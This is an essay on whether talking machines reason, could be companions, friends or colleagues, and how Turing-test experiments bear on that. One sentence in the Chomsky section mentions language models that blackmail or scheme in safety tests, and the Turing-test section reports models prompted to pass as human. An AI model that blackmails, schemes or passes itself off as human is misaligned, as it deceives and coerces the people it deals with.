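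*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, a 2026 preprint on creativity in AI, quotes the 1668 English translation of Géraud de Cordemoy's discourse on speech, in which he describes what he listened for. Other people use words that have no fixed connection with their state or surroundings, and they give him ideas that are new to him but related to something he already had in mind. Suppose you are thinking about how to mend a leaking roof, and a neighbour mentions that the tiles from the old barn would fit. You hadn't thought of the barn, but the remark is relevant to your problem. An echo could not have made it, because an echo only repeats what you said. A recording might contain the sentence, but it would be extremely unlikely to play it at the right moment.

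Cordemoy concluded that other bodies like his have souls united to them. He therefore relied on both likeness of body and apt speech. If mechanisms can talk aptly, his argument no longer works as he stated it, but hardly anyone would start to doubt that their neighbours have minds. A neighbour still has the same kind of body and history as oneself, much as Descartes said of infants.

### Two parrots and a talking machine

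John Locke asked what people would conclude if an animal could hold a conversation. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* he retells a story that the diplomat Sir William Temple heard from Prince Maurice of Nassau, about an old parrot in Brazil. The parrot remarked on how many white men had come in with the prince. The prince asked where it came from, whom it belonged to and what it did there, and it answered that it looked after the chickens. When he laughed, it said that it knew very well how to do this, and clucked. The prince did not know the language, so he used two interpreters and questioned them separately, and they agreed on what the parrot had said.

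The prince was sensible to use more than one interpreter, because a single interpreter could have invented the parrot's witty answers. But the parrot could still have been trained to give a few stock answers to a few stock questions. Locke was less interested in whether the story was true than in what we would call such a creature. He thought that people who heard a parrot reason would call it a very intelligent and rational parrot, not a man. Apt speech could therefore show that something reasons without showing that it is human. Descartes did not separate reasoning from being human when he presented his tests as ways to recognise "real men".

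Denis Diderot, in his *Philosophical Thoughts*, avoids the worry about stock answers by imagining a parrot that could answer everything. He writes that he would declare without hesitation that such a parrot was a thinking being. He judges by whether one statement follows from another and whether the reasoning holds together, not by what is inside the parrot. Diderot keeps Descartes's sign of a mind but drops the claim that only human beings could show it.

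Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a physician, disputed the claim that a machine could not talk as people do. Jacques de Vaucanson had become famous for a mechanical duck and an automaton that played the flute. In *Man a Machine*, La Mettrie writes that the flute player took more skill to make than the duck, and that a talking machine would take still more, but that nobody should now regard one as impossible. He also thought that a teacher might get an ape to speak by the methods then used with deaf pupils. He considered a human being a machine that talks, so he thought making another would not take a miracle. But he had no design for one, and Vaucanson's devices gave him little support, because the second step of Descartes's argument allows for a machine that plays a fixed set of tunes.

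### Which step do language models put in doubt?

A language model can hold a conversation about tax, grief or the rules of cricket. If it replies aptly on any subject, then the fifth step of Descartes's argument is false and at least one of the earlier steps must be wrong. One possibility is that the machine has what Descartes called reason, which he believed no machine could have. The other is that it has no reason and manages with organs alone, in which case apt speech does not need reason and is not a certain sign of it.

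Descartes set a low standard for apt replies. Even the dullest people meet it, and so do the mad, whose talk is relevant without following reason. Language models make things up and miss the point, so a defender of Descartes could still deny that their replies are apt. But a false reply can still be relevant, as when a speaker confidently misreports a cricket score.

The argument fails at its second step, which claims that each arrangement of organs serves only some particular action. A language model uses the same set of internal numbers whether the subject is tax or grief. It does not need a separate part for each possible remark, so it can reply to a sentence that nobody has written before.

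Alan Turing's work gave reason to doubt this step well before language models. In a 1937 paper, which *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* cites in its account of modern linguistics, he showed that a single machine, given the right instructions, can compute any sequence that any machine can compute. An ordinary computer can work out a payroll and then play chess without anyone changing its parts. In this sense a machine can be a universal instrument. Machines that converse later showed that apt conversation is among the things a machine can compute, which Turing's result had not established.

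Descartes was right that good conversation requires a general capacity rather than a store of separate responses. But he was wrong to suppose that an arrangement of physical parts could not produce this capacity. It remains open whether a language model's general capacity should be called reason, because his argument identifies reason only by what it can do.

Descartes expected a machine to fail both of his tests because they rest on the same step. In fact a machine can pass one and fail the other, since a plain chatbot can explain how to change a wheel but cannot change one. A model with tools or a robot body can do more, so we now have to ask how far a particular system's competence extends. A failure at some point shows a limit to what the system can do. It would prove that the system has no mind only if reason could never fail in unfamiliar situations, and human reason often does.

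### Chomsky's three conditions

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks Descartes had noticed what Chomsky calls the creative aspect of language use, which involves more than the ability to produce many sentences. Ordinary speech is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to the number of different things a person can say. It is also free of stimulus control, meaning nothing in the surroundings determines what a person says. Finally, it is appropriate to the situation, unlike random babble, which could meet the first two conditions.

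The unbounded range of speech is now easy to explain. Suppose a rule puts "Anna said that", or the same phrase with one of nine other names, in front of any sentence. Starting from "it rained", the rule gives ten sentences when applied once, a hundred when applied twice, and 10*ⁿ* when applied *n* times. Descartes's craftsman would have needed a separate organ for each of them. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition study systems of such rules, and *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* uses the word "productivity" for the capacity they give a speaker. How people use that capacity to say something suitable is a separate problem, which Chomsky does not think anyone has solved.

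In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to explain what people say by the stimuli that control it. On Skinner's account, somebody who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to some property of the painting. Chomsky replied that the person could also have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, or asked whether you remembered last summer's camping trip. Skinner could name a different stimulus for each remark, but only after hearing it, so the stimulus could not be used to predict what the person would say.

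Chomsky says that a machine may be impelled to act in a certain way but cannot be inclined to, while people are often inclined to act without being impelled. If a stranger asks you the time, you are inclined to look at your watch, but you could remark on the rain instead, or walk on.

### Do language models meet them?

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* accepts that language models are highly productive but argues that they are not creative in Chomsky's sense. A model produces an output whenever it receives a prompt and produces nothing without one, so the stimulus is always easy to find. The preprint also concludes that a model's replies are appropriate only in a lesser sense. When GPT-2 appeared in 2019, its developers at OpenAI described it as far from usable for practical purposes. Its successors did better because people kept reshaping the models towards what they found useful.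 The preprint calls this functional appropriateness, meaning that the output either serves somebody's purpose or is a malfunction.

Impressive results do not affect this argument. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, but according to the preprint, the disproof is just another output triggered by a prompt. The same applies to models that blackmail or scheme in safety tests, since their behaviour is still a function of the test.

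The preprint argues that models that act through tools are still carrying out what somebody asked for, even when they work for a long time without further instructions. It discusses Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days the agents had posted more than 120,000 times, on topics that included forming a union and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. But people had to register their agents and direct them to post, and the site regularly sent the agents a signal encouraging them to take part. The preprint also argues, correctly it seems, that starting an agent off at random would not help, because random behaviour is not appropriate behaviour.

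The argument from the prompt is weaker. A prompt explains why a model says something at all, but Chomsky and Skinner disagreed over how to explain what a person says. A model shown a picture of a Dutch interior and asked to comment may mention the light, the date or the crooked frame, and we can't tell which from the prompt. Calling the crooked frame the stimulus after the model has mentioned it repeats the move that Chomsky objected to in Skinner. And if scheming, blackmail, a new religion and a mathematical discovery all count as functions of the input, it is hard to think of anything a model could say that would count against the claim.

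The philosopher Georges Rey, whom the preprint quotes as an opponent, holds that what people say is as compelled as the motions of a machine, though its causes may lie in the brain and in years of experience and be far too many to trace. The preprint answers that nobody has found these causes, and that calling them causes anyway assumes the conclusion. But it accepts that science might explain ordinary speech one day. We do not know whether human speech is "free of stimulus control" if that means it has no sufficient cause. If the phrase means only that an observer cannot predict the words from the surroundings, people meet the condition, and language models probably do too.

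People still differ from chatbots in that they start conversations unprompted, refuse some that others want, and keep thinking between them. A plain chatbot does nothing between messages, although a programmer could change that with a loop that keeps calling the model. The two sides disagree about whether such a loop would give the model inclinations of its own or just more prompts.

None of this would help a caller to the bank's helpline. The automated voice responds when the caller speaks and stays on the subject of the missing payment, but so would a human clerk, whose job is to answer questions. As long as both only reply, the caller cannot tell from the conversation which of them could have done otherwise.

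## Could it be a companion?

A caller wants one thing from the voice on a bank's helpline, but people expect more of a dinner guest. According to Wyard, Brian Cantwell Smith noted that anything that could speak to us was once something we could hope to have as a dinner guest. Wyard adds that a car or a computer might now start a conversation, though he thinks such devices are still merely machines.

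We know the remark only through Wyard. Smith was teaching cognitive science and computer science at Indiana University in the late 1990s, according to Counterbalance's *Brian Cantwell-Smith*. He later held a chair in "Artificial Intelligence and the Human" at Toronto, according to *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a friend's tribute after his death. Richardson and Slack's *Faith in Science* (2001) includes a long interview with him about computers, meaning and religion, but he doesn't mention the dinner in it.

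The remark is a joke that contains two inferences. The first is that if a thing talks, it could be a guest. The second is that if it could be a guest, it is an agent, and very likely a person. Both inferences were safe when parrots and echoes were the only things besides people that produced words.

Talking machines undermine either the inference from speech to company or the inference from company to agency, depending on what we mean by company. A satnav talks, but it can't decide whether to come, turn up late, take offence at a joke or invite you back. If a guest must be able to do these things, we can't infer company from speech. If company only means conversation that a person would enjoy over a meal, a chatbot can supply it. We can then still infer company from speech, but it becomes doubtful that good company has to be an agent. Hoffmann's clockwork Olympia, a success at tea parties,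 is an earlier fictional example of good company that isn't an agent.

The dinner test is therefore not much use until we decide whether a companion has to care about the people it is with or only behave as if it did.

### The automatic sweetheart

As a pragmatist, William James looked for the meaning of a belief in the difference it makes to experience and conduct. He once argued that if the world's history were over, it would make no difference whether God or mere matter had produced it, since the facts would be the same. He later came to think this was a mistake, and explained why in a footnote to *The Pragmatist Account of Truth and Its Misunderstanders* (1908).

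James asks us to imagine a body without a soul that nobody could tell apart from a living young woman. She laughs, talks, blushes and nurses her lover when he is ill, all as tactfully as if she had a soul. James is sure nobody would regard her as the full equivalent of a living woman, because we crave inward sympathy and recognition, and value kind treatment mainly as an expression of them.

James meant this to show that a belief can matter in practice even when every outward fact stays the same. If matter did everything God does, people would still have no being who recognised them. By his own description, nobody could detect a soulless sweetheart, so he was not offering a test for one.

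The philosopher E. A. Singer replied in *Mind as an Observable Object* (1911) that he could not see what the lover's doubt would amount to. If he came to believe that his sweetheart had no soul, he could only mean that he feared how she would behave later, perhaps because he had noticed a stifled yawn or a hardening of the eye. For Singer, to believe that someone is conscious is to expect certain behaviour from them, and more observation can confirm or refute the belief. On this view, if the sweetheart's behaviour really is fixed for good, the lover has nothing left to doubt.

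Singer is probably right about most real suspicions between lovers. But suppose a widow finds papers showing that her husband had married her for a monthly fee and thought her dull. He never let it show, and she need not fear what he will do next, yet she would still feel she had lost something. Singer could fairly answer that the papers are part of the husband's conduct, along with whatever he said to the person who paid him. But this extends "behaviour" far beyond what a companion does in company. For a machine, the equivalent evidence would include records of how its makers trained it.

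James's claim about what people want has some experimental support. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people sympathetic replies written by a language model, and varied whether they said the author was a human or a machine. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. These results show that people value such words as a sign that the author feels something, as James said, but not whether the author does in a given case.

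### A pen-pal for life

James's lover believes that his sweetheart is an automaton, but in a version by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, nobody suspects the machine. Harnad's story outline, *The Turing Test (draft)*, is about a large prize for a machine that can keep up a personal email correspondence with 100 people, almost daily for a year, without any of them suspecting what it is.

An executive named Will Wills claims the prize. His machine has taken almost two years because twelve of the pen-pals gave up along the way and Wills had to replace them. None of the twelve had guessed that they were writing to a machine. They had fallen out with their correspondent over one thing or another. One replacement is Wills's fiancée, Roseanna, who falls in love with a pen-pal called Christian and breaks off the engagement. When she learns that Christian is a machine, she asks to see him and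 finds a rather crude assembly of robot parts in a dark room. She still asks to take him home. Christian sends her a last love poem and melts himself down.

The argument behind the story assumes that the letters are the only evidence anyone has, and that they never give cause for doubt, even over a lifetime. Harnad asks what we should conclude on learning that a machine wrote them. He thinks it would be arbitrary to decide that nobody had understood a word, because we have no better evidence that other people understand.

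That last claim seems too strong. Even with a human pen-pal we never meet, we have evidence beyond the letters, because we know the writer is the same kind of being as we are. Descartes relied on this when he credited infants with minds before they could talk. Learning that Christian is a machine removes this evidence, so Roseanna could become less sure of him without being arbitrary. But a year of perceptive letters is still evidence, so it would be arbitrary for her to become certain that nobody was there.

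Harnad also does not believe that just any machine could keep up the correspondence. He gives Christian cameras, hands and a kind of upbringing in a laboratory, where Christian learns about objects by handling them and about people by dealing with them. The correspondence never tests these abilities directly, but Harnad includes them because he doubts that a program could write sensibly for a lifetime about everything people see, taste and touch without being able to do any of those things itself. He also accepts John Searle's argument that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, because a person could follow a program for answering Chinese letters without understanding any Chinese.

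Language models make this combination of views harder to hold. A model can write about the taste of a peach after training on nothing but text. In a note that follows the story, Harnad calls GPT a non-starter because it extrapolates from the words of people who had the contact with the world that it lacks. But if such a model kept up a faultless correspondence for years, Harnad would have to accept either that it understood or that something that understands nothing can write such letters. If he accepted the second, doubting Christian would no longer be arbitrary.

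A year of letters is still a much harder test than a short chat. The writer has to ask in June about a sister's illness mentioned in March, and must not contradict in autumn what it said about its own childhood in spring. Stored notes on past conversations would help a machine do this. But consistency over a year is evidence of a good memory and a stable character. It doesn't show whether the writer loves the recipient, which is what Roseanna wanted to know about Christian.

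### The craftsman's garden

Stanley Cavell, in *The Claim of Reason* (1979), describes a series of visits to a craftsman's garden. On an early visit, the guest meets what he takes to be the craftsman's friend, until the craftsman exposes the machinery. The craftsman keeps improving the figure. On each visit it moves and talks more naturally, and when he opens it, the inside looks less like clockwork and more like a human body. Finally, when the craftsman comes at it with a knife, the figure struggles and cries out that it hurts. The craftsman is delighted, because he designed it to struggle, but the guest wonders whether he should step in.

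Here the figure's origin stays the same, and the guest knows it throughout, while everything else about the figure improves. Cavell asks when, if ever, the guest should stop treating the figure as a device, but he does not name a visit. He wants to show that the guest is waiting for a discovery that will never come. Neither looking inside the figure nor hearing its cry of pain has settled the matter. For Cavell, knowing that somebody is in pain requires both good evidence and acknowledging the pain, by helping or at least by feeling that it calls for a response from you. If the guest stays seated, he has still responded, and he is responsible for that response.

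This is hard to dismiss if you picture yourself in the garden, but the guest stops investigating early. "Built in" could mean that the craftsman fitted a cry that goes off when a knife comes near, as in the kind of machine Descartes had already imagined. It could also mean that he built a body that registers damage, remembers it and makes an effort to avoid it. The guest could find out which by asking to see the plans. That might not prove that the figure feels pain, and he would still have to decide what to do, but he would have much better grounds for his decision.

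### Quarrelling with a machine and managing one

In the interview that Richardson and Slack published, Smith says that computers are "participants in the world, along with us". He means that they have economic and ethical properties and affect political decisions. The philosopher P. F. Strawson had used a more demanding idea of a participant in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), an essay about free will.

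If a man treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you resent him only for the contempt. Strawson points out that resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are reactions to the good or ill will that other people show us. Dealing with somebody as a participant means being open to these reactions. The alternative, which he calls the objective attitude, is to see a person as something to manage, cure, train or avoid.

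Excuses show the difference. "He didn't see your hand" removes your reason for resentment, but the man is still a participant, somebody you could resent tomorrow. If you hear instead that he is delirious, then for the moment he isn't someone you can sensibly resent at all. We can also take the objective attitude towards a healthy adult, perhaps because we're tired of being involved, but Strawson doubts that anyone could live that way all the time.

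He also observes that if your attitude to somebody is wholly objective, you can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but you can only pretend to reason or quarrel with him. For the dinner test, this means that talking to a thing is not enough to make it a participant.

Harnad's twelve pen-pals quarrelled in earnest because they thought they were writing to people. Users who know they are talking to a machine also have such feelings. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, cite a user who told a chatbot, "I know you are not real", and then sent it pictures of a family trip to Disneyland and thanked it. They also note that people tend to blame chatbots for mistakes, whether or not they think the blame makes sense. But people also get angry at printers, so the feelings alone can't show that a machine is a participant.

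A better guide is how you can respond when something goes wrong. If a friend says something cruel, you can ask her to explain herself, and her apology matters because she could have refused to give it. If a chatbot says something cruel, you can only manage it, by asking for another answer, changing its settings or complaining to the company. It may also apologise, but if it would have done so whether or not it was at fault, the apology gives you no reason to think it recognises what it did to you.

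Symons and Abumusab ask how little a thing needs to count as a social agent. They object to what they call threshold accounts, which draw one line between agents and everything else, near the abilities of a normal adult. On their view, agency comes in different kinds and degrees. A car's autopilot may brake faster than any driver but have hardly any social agency. In a narrow street in Lisbon, people may expect a car to mount the edge of a crowded pavement to let an ambulance past, while people in San Francisco would find this alarming. An autopilot with no information about the local custom can't take part in it.

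Symons and Abumusab then borrow three conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency. An agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, be a source of activity itself, and regulate what it does by some norm. A gliding bird meets the second condition when it adjusts its flight, but a drifting cloud does not. They argue that chatbots meet all three within a conversation, because there is somebody or something on the other side of the exchange, it shapes its replies by its own internal constraints, and it follows rules about what to say. DeepMind, for example, gave its chatbot Sparrow 23 rules of conversation.

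This is a generous reading of conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues tied to self-maintenance. Sparrow's rules came from DeepMind, and nothing happens to Sparrow if it breaks one. It is also unclear which individual the user is talking to. Harnad's machine wrote to each of its pen-pals under a different name, so there may have been a hundred companions, or one, or none. Symons and Abumusab think it begs the question to deny that a real conversation takes place because one party is not an agent. They have a point, but it would also beg the question to infer an agent from our calling the exchange a conversation.

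Even if their argument succeeds, it does not show that a chatbot is a participant in Strawson's sense. Symons and Abumusab say that a thing can be a social agent without being a moral agent, and that recognising a chatbot's agency need not make it a proper subject of praise or blame. They add that its status can't depend on its users' opinions. So a chatbot could count as an agent because what it says changes a marriage or an election, and resenting it could still be a mistake.

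### Friends

Friendship requires more than participation, since we can resent a stranger. Philosophers still take most of its conditions from Aristotle. Friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and each knows that the other does. They are honest with each other, have roughly equal standing, and do things together.

Doing things together is the easiest of these for a machine. A chatbot can play a word game or help to plan a garden, but it can't do the digging without a body. It can also be honest, though its makers don't always want it to be. Symons and Abumusab note that many chatbots say "I", mention histories that they don't have, and pretend to have bodies, because developers want users to feel engaged and to trust them. DeepMind built Sparrow to avoid this kind of deception. A companion could also tell users that it had no childhood, though it might attract fewer customers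 if it did.

Equality is more difficult. A user can switch a companion off, and the companion has no life elsewhere. Symons and Abumusab discuss the extreme case of sex robots, whose users can satisfy themselves without having to consider another person's wishes. A friendship between people is a poor one if only one side ever has to give way. A designer could build a machine that refused some requests and made demands, but it would make those demands because somebody had decided that users would like them.

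In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher readily accepts that a robot can be a friend in Aristotle's lesser senses, as somebody useful or pleasant to be with. He finds full friendship harder to defend, especially its requirement of mutual goodwill. Danaher argues that you can't inspect your best friend's feelings, so you believe she wishes you well because she has behaved like a friend consistently, over a long time and in many situations. If her behaviour justifies that belief, the same behaviour should justify it about a robot. He regards the remaining gaps, such as inequality and a narrow range of shared activities, as mostly technical problems that better robots could reduce.

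The usual objection is that acting like a friend is not friendship if no concern lies behind it. If a friend visited you in hospital every day, the visits would matter to you because you took them to show that he wanted to see you. If you then found out that he came only out of duty and would rather be anywhere else, you would learn that he was less of a friend than you had thought, even though he had been cheerful on every visit.

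Danaher can reply that you learned this from more behaviour, such as a remark he made to a nurse. This is Singer's answer to James again, and it shows that we can find out about concern only through what somebody does and says, or through what we can learn about how they work. It doesn't follow that concern is only the performance, any more than influenza is only a fever.

Even as evidence, the same performance may be weaker when it comes from a robot. People get tired, bored and busy, so someone who does not care about you will rarely stay kind for more than a few years. A machine that doesn't tire could easily stay kind for longer, whether or not it cared about you. Danaher's argument works only if lasting kindness is equally good evidence in both cases, so he would have to show that an indifferent robot would slip up about as often as an indifferent person.

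Being a charming companion for years is not enough to prove that a machine cares about anyone, though a machine might still be able to.

### Colleagues

In *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* (2020), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that a robot could much more easily be a good colleague than a friend or lover, because a colleague doesn't have to love you. Good colleagues are reliable, do their share, communicate well and are pleasant to work with, and a robot could behave in most of these ways. Nyholm and Smids accept that we care a great deal about the inner lives of friends and lovers, but they think we care less about those of colleagues. Some people already treat the robots they work with as colleagues, and Nyholm and Smids ask whether this has to be a mistake.

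They seem to be right about much of working life. If someone always checks your figures properly, you may not mind that he finds you tiresome. But people also ask colleagues to cover for them, to keep a confidence, and to tell the boss when a plan is stupid. These favours depend on whose side the colleague is on. A robot that reports every conversation to the employer may be very reliable but still a bad colleague.

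Two examples from Smith's interview suggest when reliability is not enough. He said that when landing in fog at San Francisco, he was glad that radar could guide the plane down, so the pilots did not have to look for the runway. But he and others had founded an organisation of computer professionals partly because they worried about systems that would leave about eight minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. Smith thought that neither a person nor a machine should make such a decision in that time. He later argued in more detail that computers calculate without judging. A colleague who only lands planes in fog may not need the kind of judgment he had in mind, but most people at work occasionally do.

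Symons and Abumusab discuss Duet, an assistant Google planned that could attend a meeting in a user's place, deliver the main points and take notes. They ask whether colleagues would put up with talking to somebody's proxy, and what would happen if everybody sent one. Even if the notes were excellent, if you wanted to change the mind of a colleague who had sent a proxy, you would have to hope that she read them, because the proxy could not change her mind for her.

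Wyard warns against a related mistake in his account of Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It outdid human judgment at chess, but one of its developers said the techniques meant to imitate human judgment had "failed miserably". So a machine that does a colleague's job well may not do it the way a colleague would. For many jobs the difference won't matter, which makes the role of colleague a weak test of agency.

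### People who already keep company with machines

In April 2019 Anne Aronsson visited a nursing home in Tokyo with about 150 residents. She found Eriko, a healthy and mentally alert woman of 75, talking to Pepper, a white plastic robot about 120 centimetres tall with large eyes and a childlike voice. They talked about what Eriko had eaten and what she would do that afternoon. Eriko told Pepper that it made her happy, and the conversation went on for about ten minutes. One caregiver found such conversations disconcerting. "It's just a puppet," she said, "but we all pretend it's natural." Aronsson and Holm (2020), in *Conceptualizing Robotic Agency*, also report that some residents had been openly hostile to Pepper at first.

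Others pay for a chatbot's company. Symons and Abumusab describe CarynAI, a chatbot that the internet personality Caryn Marjorie sold as a "virtual girlfriend" version of herself. It cost a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers by May 2023.

Recent experiments suggest that the comfort is real. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. Their loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than after watching videos online. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction than how well the chatbot performed in other respects.

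Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found a less encouraging pattern over several weeks. They randomly assigned whether participants wrote or spoke to ChatGPT, and whether they discussed personal or other matters. Participants who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier, see less of other people and depend on it more emotionally. Since participants decided how long to talk, this does not show that heavy use made them lonely. Lonely people may have talked more. The two results are compatible, because a conversation can improve someone's mood for an evening without giving them more friends.

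All this is very weak evidence that chatbots are agents. People would probably keep company with a fluent machine whether or not it was an agent, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. People also tell their troubles to diaries, and children grieve for lost dolls. Feeling heard is a state of the speaker, who can feel heard even when the listener isn't paying attention. The evidence does show that a thing can relieve loneliness before anyone has settled whether it is an agent.

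Aronsson and Holm conclude, more boldly, that the distinction between the agency people attribute to a robot and the agency it has in itself will become meaningless once robots interact with enough insight. They point out that human company also involves a good deal of pretence, and that people often treat a show of feeling as genuine to keep a social occasion going.

That is true of the caregivers. One of them may act cheerful for Eriko after a bad night. But she did have the bad night, and she can stop pretending, ask for a transfer or decide that she likes Eriko after all. If Pepper has nothing comparable, its performance differs from hers even when the two look alike to Eriko.

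The difference would also matter to Pepper, if it had interests. Several other nursing homes tried the robot for a month, had trouble with its charging and the screen on its chest, and returned it to the manufacturer as they would a faulty television. If they had thought of Pepper as a member of the household, they would at least have owed it an explanation for sending it away.

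## What do people conclude from talking to a machine?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden man and a hidden woman and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He offered this question as a clearer substitute for "Can machines think?"

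The judge may ask about anything. Turing imagined a judge asking for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and a player avoiding the request by saying it could never write poetry.

Turing's criterion for passing was how the machine compared with the man. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a later variant of the game, explains that the figure of 30% of judges fooled, which people sometimes take as the pass mark, belongs to a separate prediction. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also left much of the procedure open. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) notes that in 1952 he described a version with only one hidden player, either a human or a computer, but gave few details.

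### Does intelligence depend on the observer?

Turing described an earlier version of the game, using chess, in a 1948 report. A weak player faces either another weak player or somebody who works out each move from written rules, and may find it hard to tell which. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) argues that Turing later chose conversation partly as a concession to his critics.

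In the same report, Turing said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may think a machine is intelligent while another, who has found out the rules it follows, does not.

Philosophers disagree about what success in the game shows. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three answers. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive view, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking brain. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing as saying that a machine thinks if people who play the game with it react to it as a thinker.

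A joke is funny if it makes ordinary people laugh in ordinary circumstances, so it can still be funny if one tired listener doesn't laugh. In *Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'*, Proudfoot likewise counts only the reactions of normal observers in normal conditions when judging whether a machine is intelligent. She adds that the machine's own properties help to determine whether it is intelligent, so intelligence is real even though it depends partly on us. She argues in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* that the other two readings conflict with what Turing said in 1948 and 1952.

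If Proudfoot is right, a judge's reaction is part of the criterion for intelligence, whereas on the inductive view it is only evidence of it. Her reading fits the 1948 remark well, but it makes intelligence depend on who counts as a normal observer. People get used to machines, so a program that impressed everyone in one decade might impress nobody in the next. It would be odd to say that the program had stopped thinking when its code had not changed. A defender of her reading could count only the reactions of observers from one period, but would then have to explain why the reactions of later generations should not count.

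### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known set of rules made it imitate a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions.

ELIZA searches each message for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked by importance, and tries the patterns that go with the highest-ranking keyword it finds. If somebody types "I am unhappy with my brother", the pattern "I am X" picks out "unhappy with my brother" as X. The program changes "my" to "your" and puts the result into a template such as "How long have you been X?" The reply is then "How long have you been unhappy with your brother?" If ELIZA finds no keyword, it replies with something like "Please go on", or goes back to an earlier remark that contained the word "my".

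A single rule in ELIZA can answer any sentence that begins with "I am", so even this program did not need the separate organ for each remark that Descartes thought a talking machine would require. But nothing in ELIZA represents brothers or unhappiness, so Weizenbaum had it play a psychotherapist, who can ask about your brother without seeming to know anything about him.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it might one day treat patients. These reactions disturbed him. The "ELIZA effect" is now the name for the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding.

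The story about the secretary is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. We don't know what she would have answered if Weizenbaum had asked her whether the program understood her. He thought that a program stops seeming magical once somebody explains how it works, and Turing had said the same about the man who finds out the rules.

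### The trials

Until recently, hardly anyone had run Turing's game as a controlled experiment. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used the version with one hidden player. They recruited 500 people online to act as judges or as human players. Each judge exchanged typed messages for five minutes with a person, ELIZA, or one of two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers prompted the models to write like a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. They also delayed the models' messages, which would otherwise have arrived faster than a person could type.

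In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. They recognised real people as human only 67% of the time. Jones and Bergen think that people mistake humans for machines more often as they come to expect more of machines.

A judge who meets only one player may call nearly everybody human. Jones and Bergen therefore went on to the version with two hidden players, which they first reported in a 2025 preprint. In the published paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the judge uses a split screen to talk to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then picks the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. They took turns as judge and as hidden human, and completed 1,023 games.

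Each language model received one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and included recent news and details of the game. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

When the models used the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games and LLaMa-3.1, a model made by Meta, in 56%. With the plain prompt, the figures were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Judges picked ELIZA in 23% of games. Undergraduates were better judges than the online group, perhaps because they could ask each other about life on campus. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student 69% of the time.

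Because five-minute games are short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new people and 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

A judge can only compare each player with his own idea of how people and machines write, so a model may seem more human to him than a real person does. Jones and Bergen suggest that the real people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

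### How much is a verdict worth?

We can treat the judge's choice as a sign that a player is human. Its likelihood ratio is how often judges pick the person divided by how often they pick the machine. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, they picked the person 27% of the time and the machine 73% of the time:

0.27 / 0.73 ≈ 0.37

Every game has one person and one machine, so the odds that a given player is human start at 1, a probability of 50%. They fall to 0.37, or 27%, once the judge picks that player as the human, so the judge's choice is evidence that the player is the machine.

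Against ELIZA, the ratio is 0.77 / 0.23, or about 3.3, so the judge's choice was reasonable evidence. The table uses game counts from both groups of players in the five-minute trials.

| Machine | Judge picked the machine | Judge picked the person | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 185 | 69 | 0.37 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 139 | 108 | 0.78 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 47 | 76 | 1.6 |
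| GPT-4.5 without persona | 50 | 91 | 1.8 |
| ELIZA | 31 | 102 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 27 | 98 | 3.6 |

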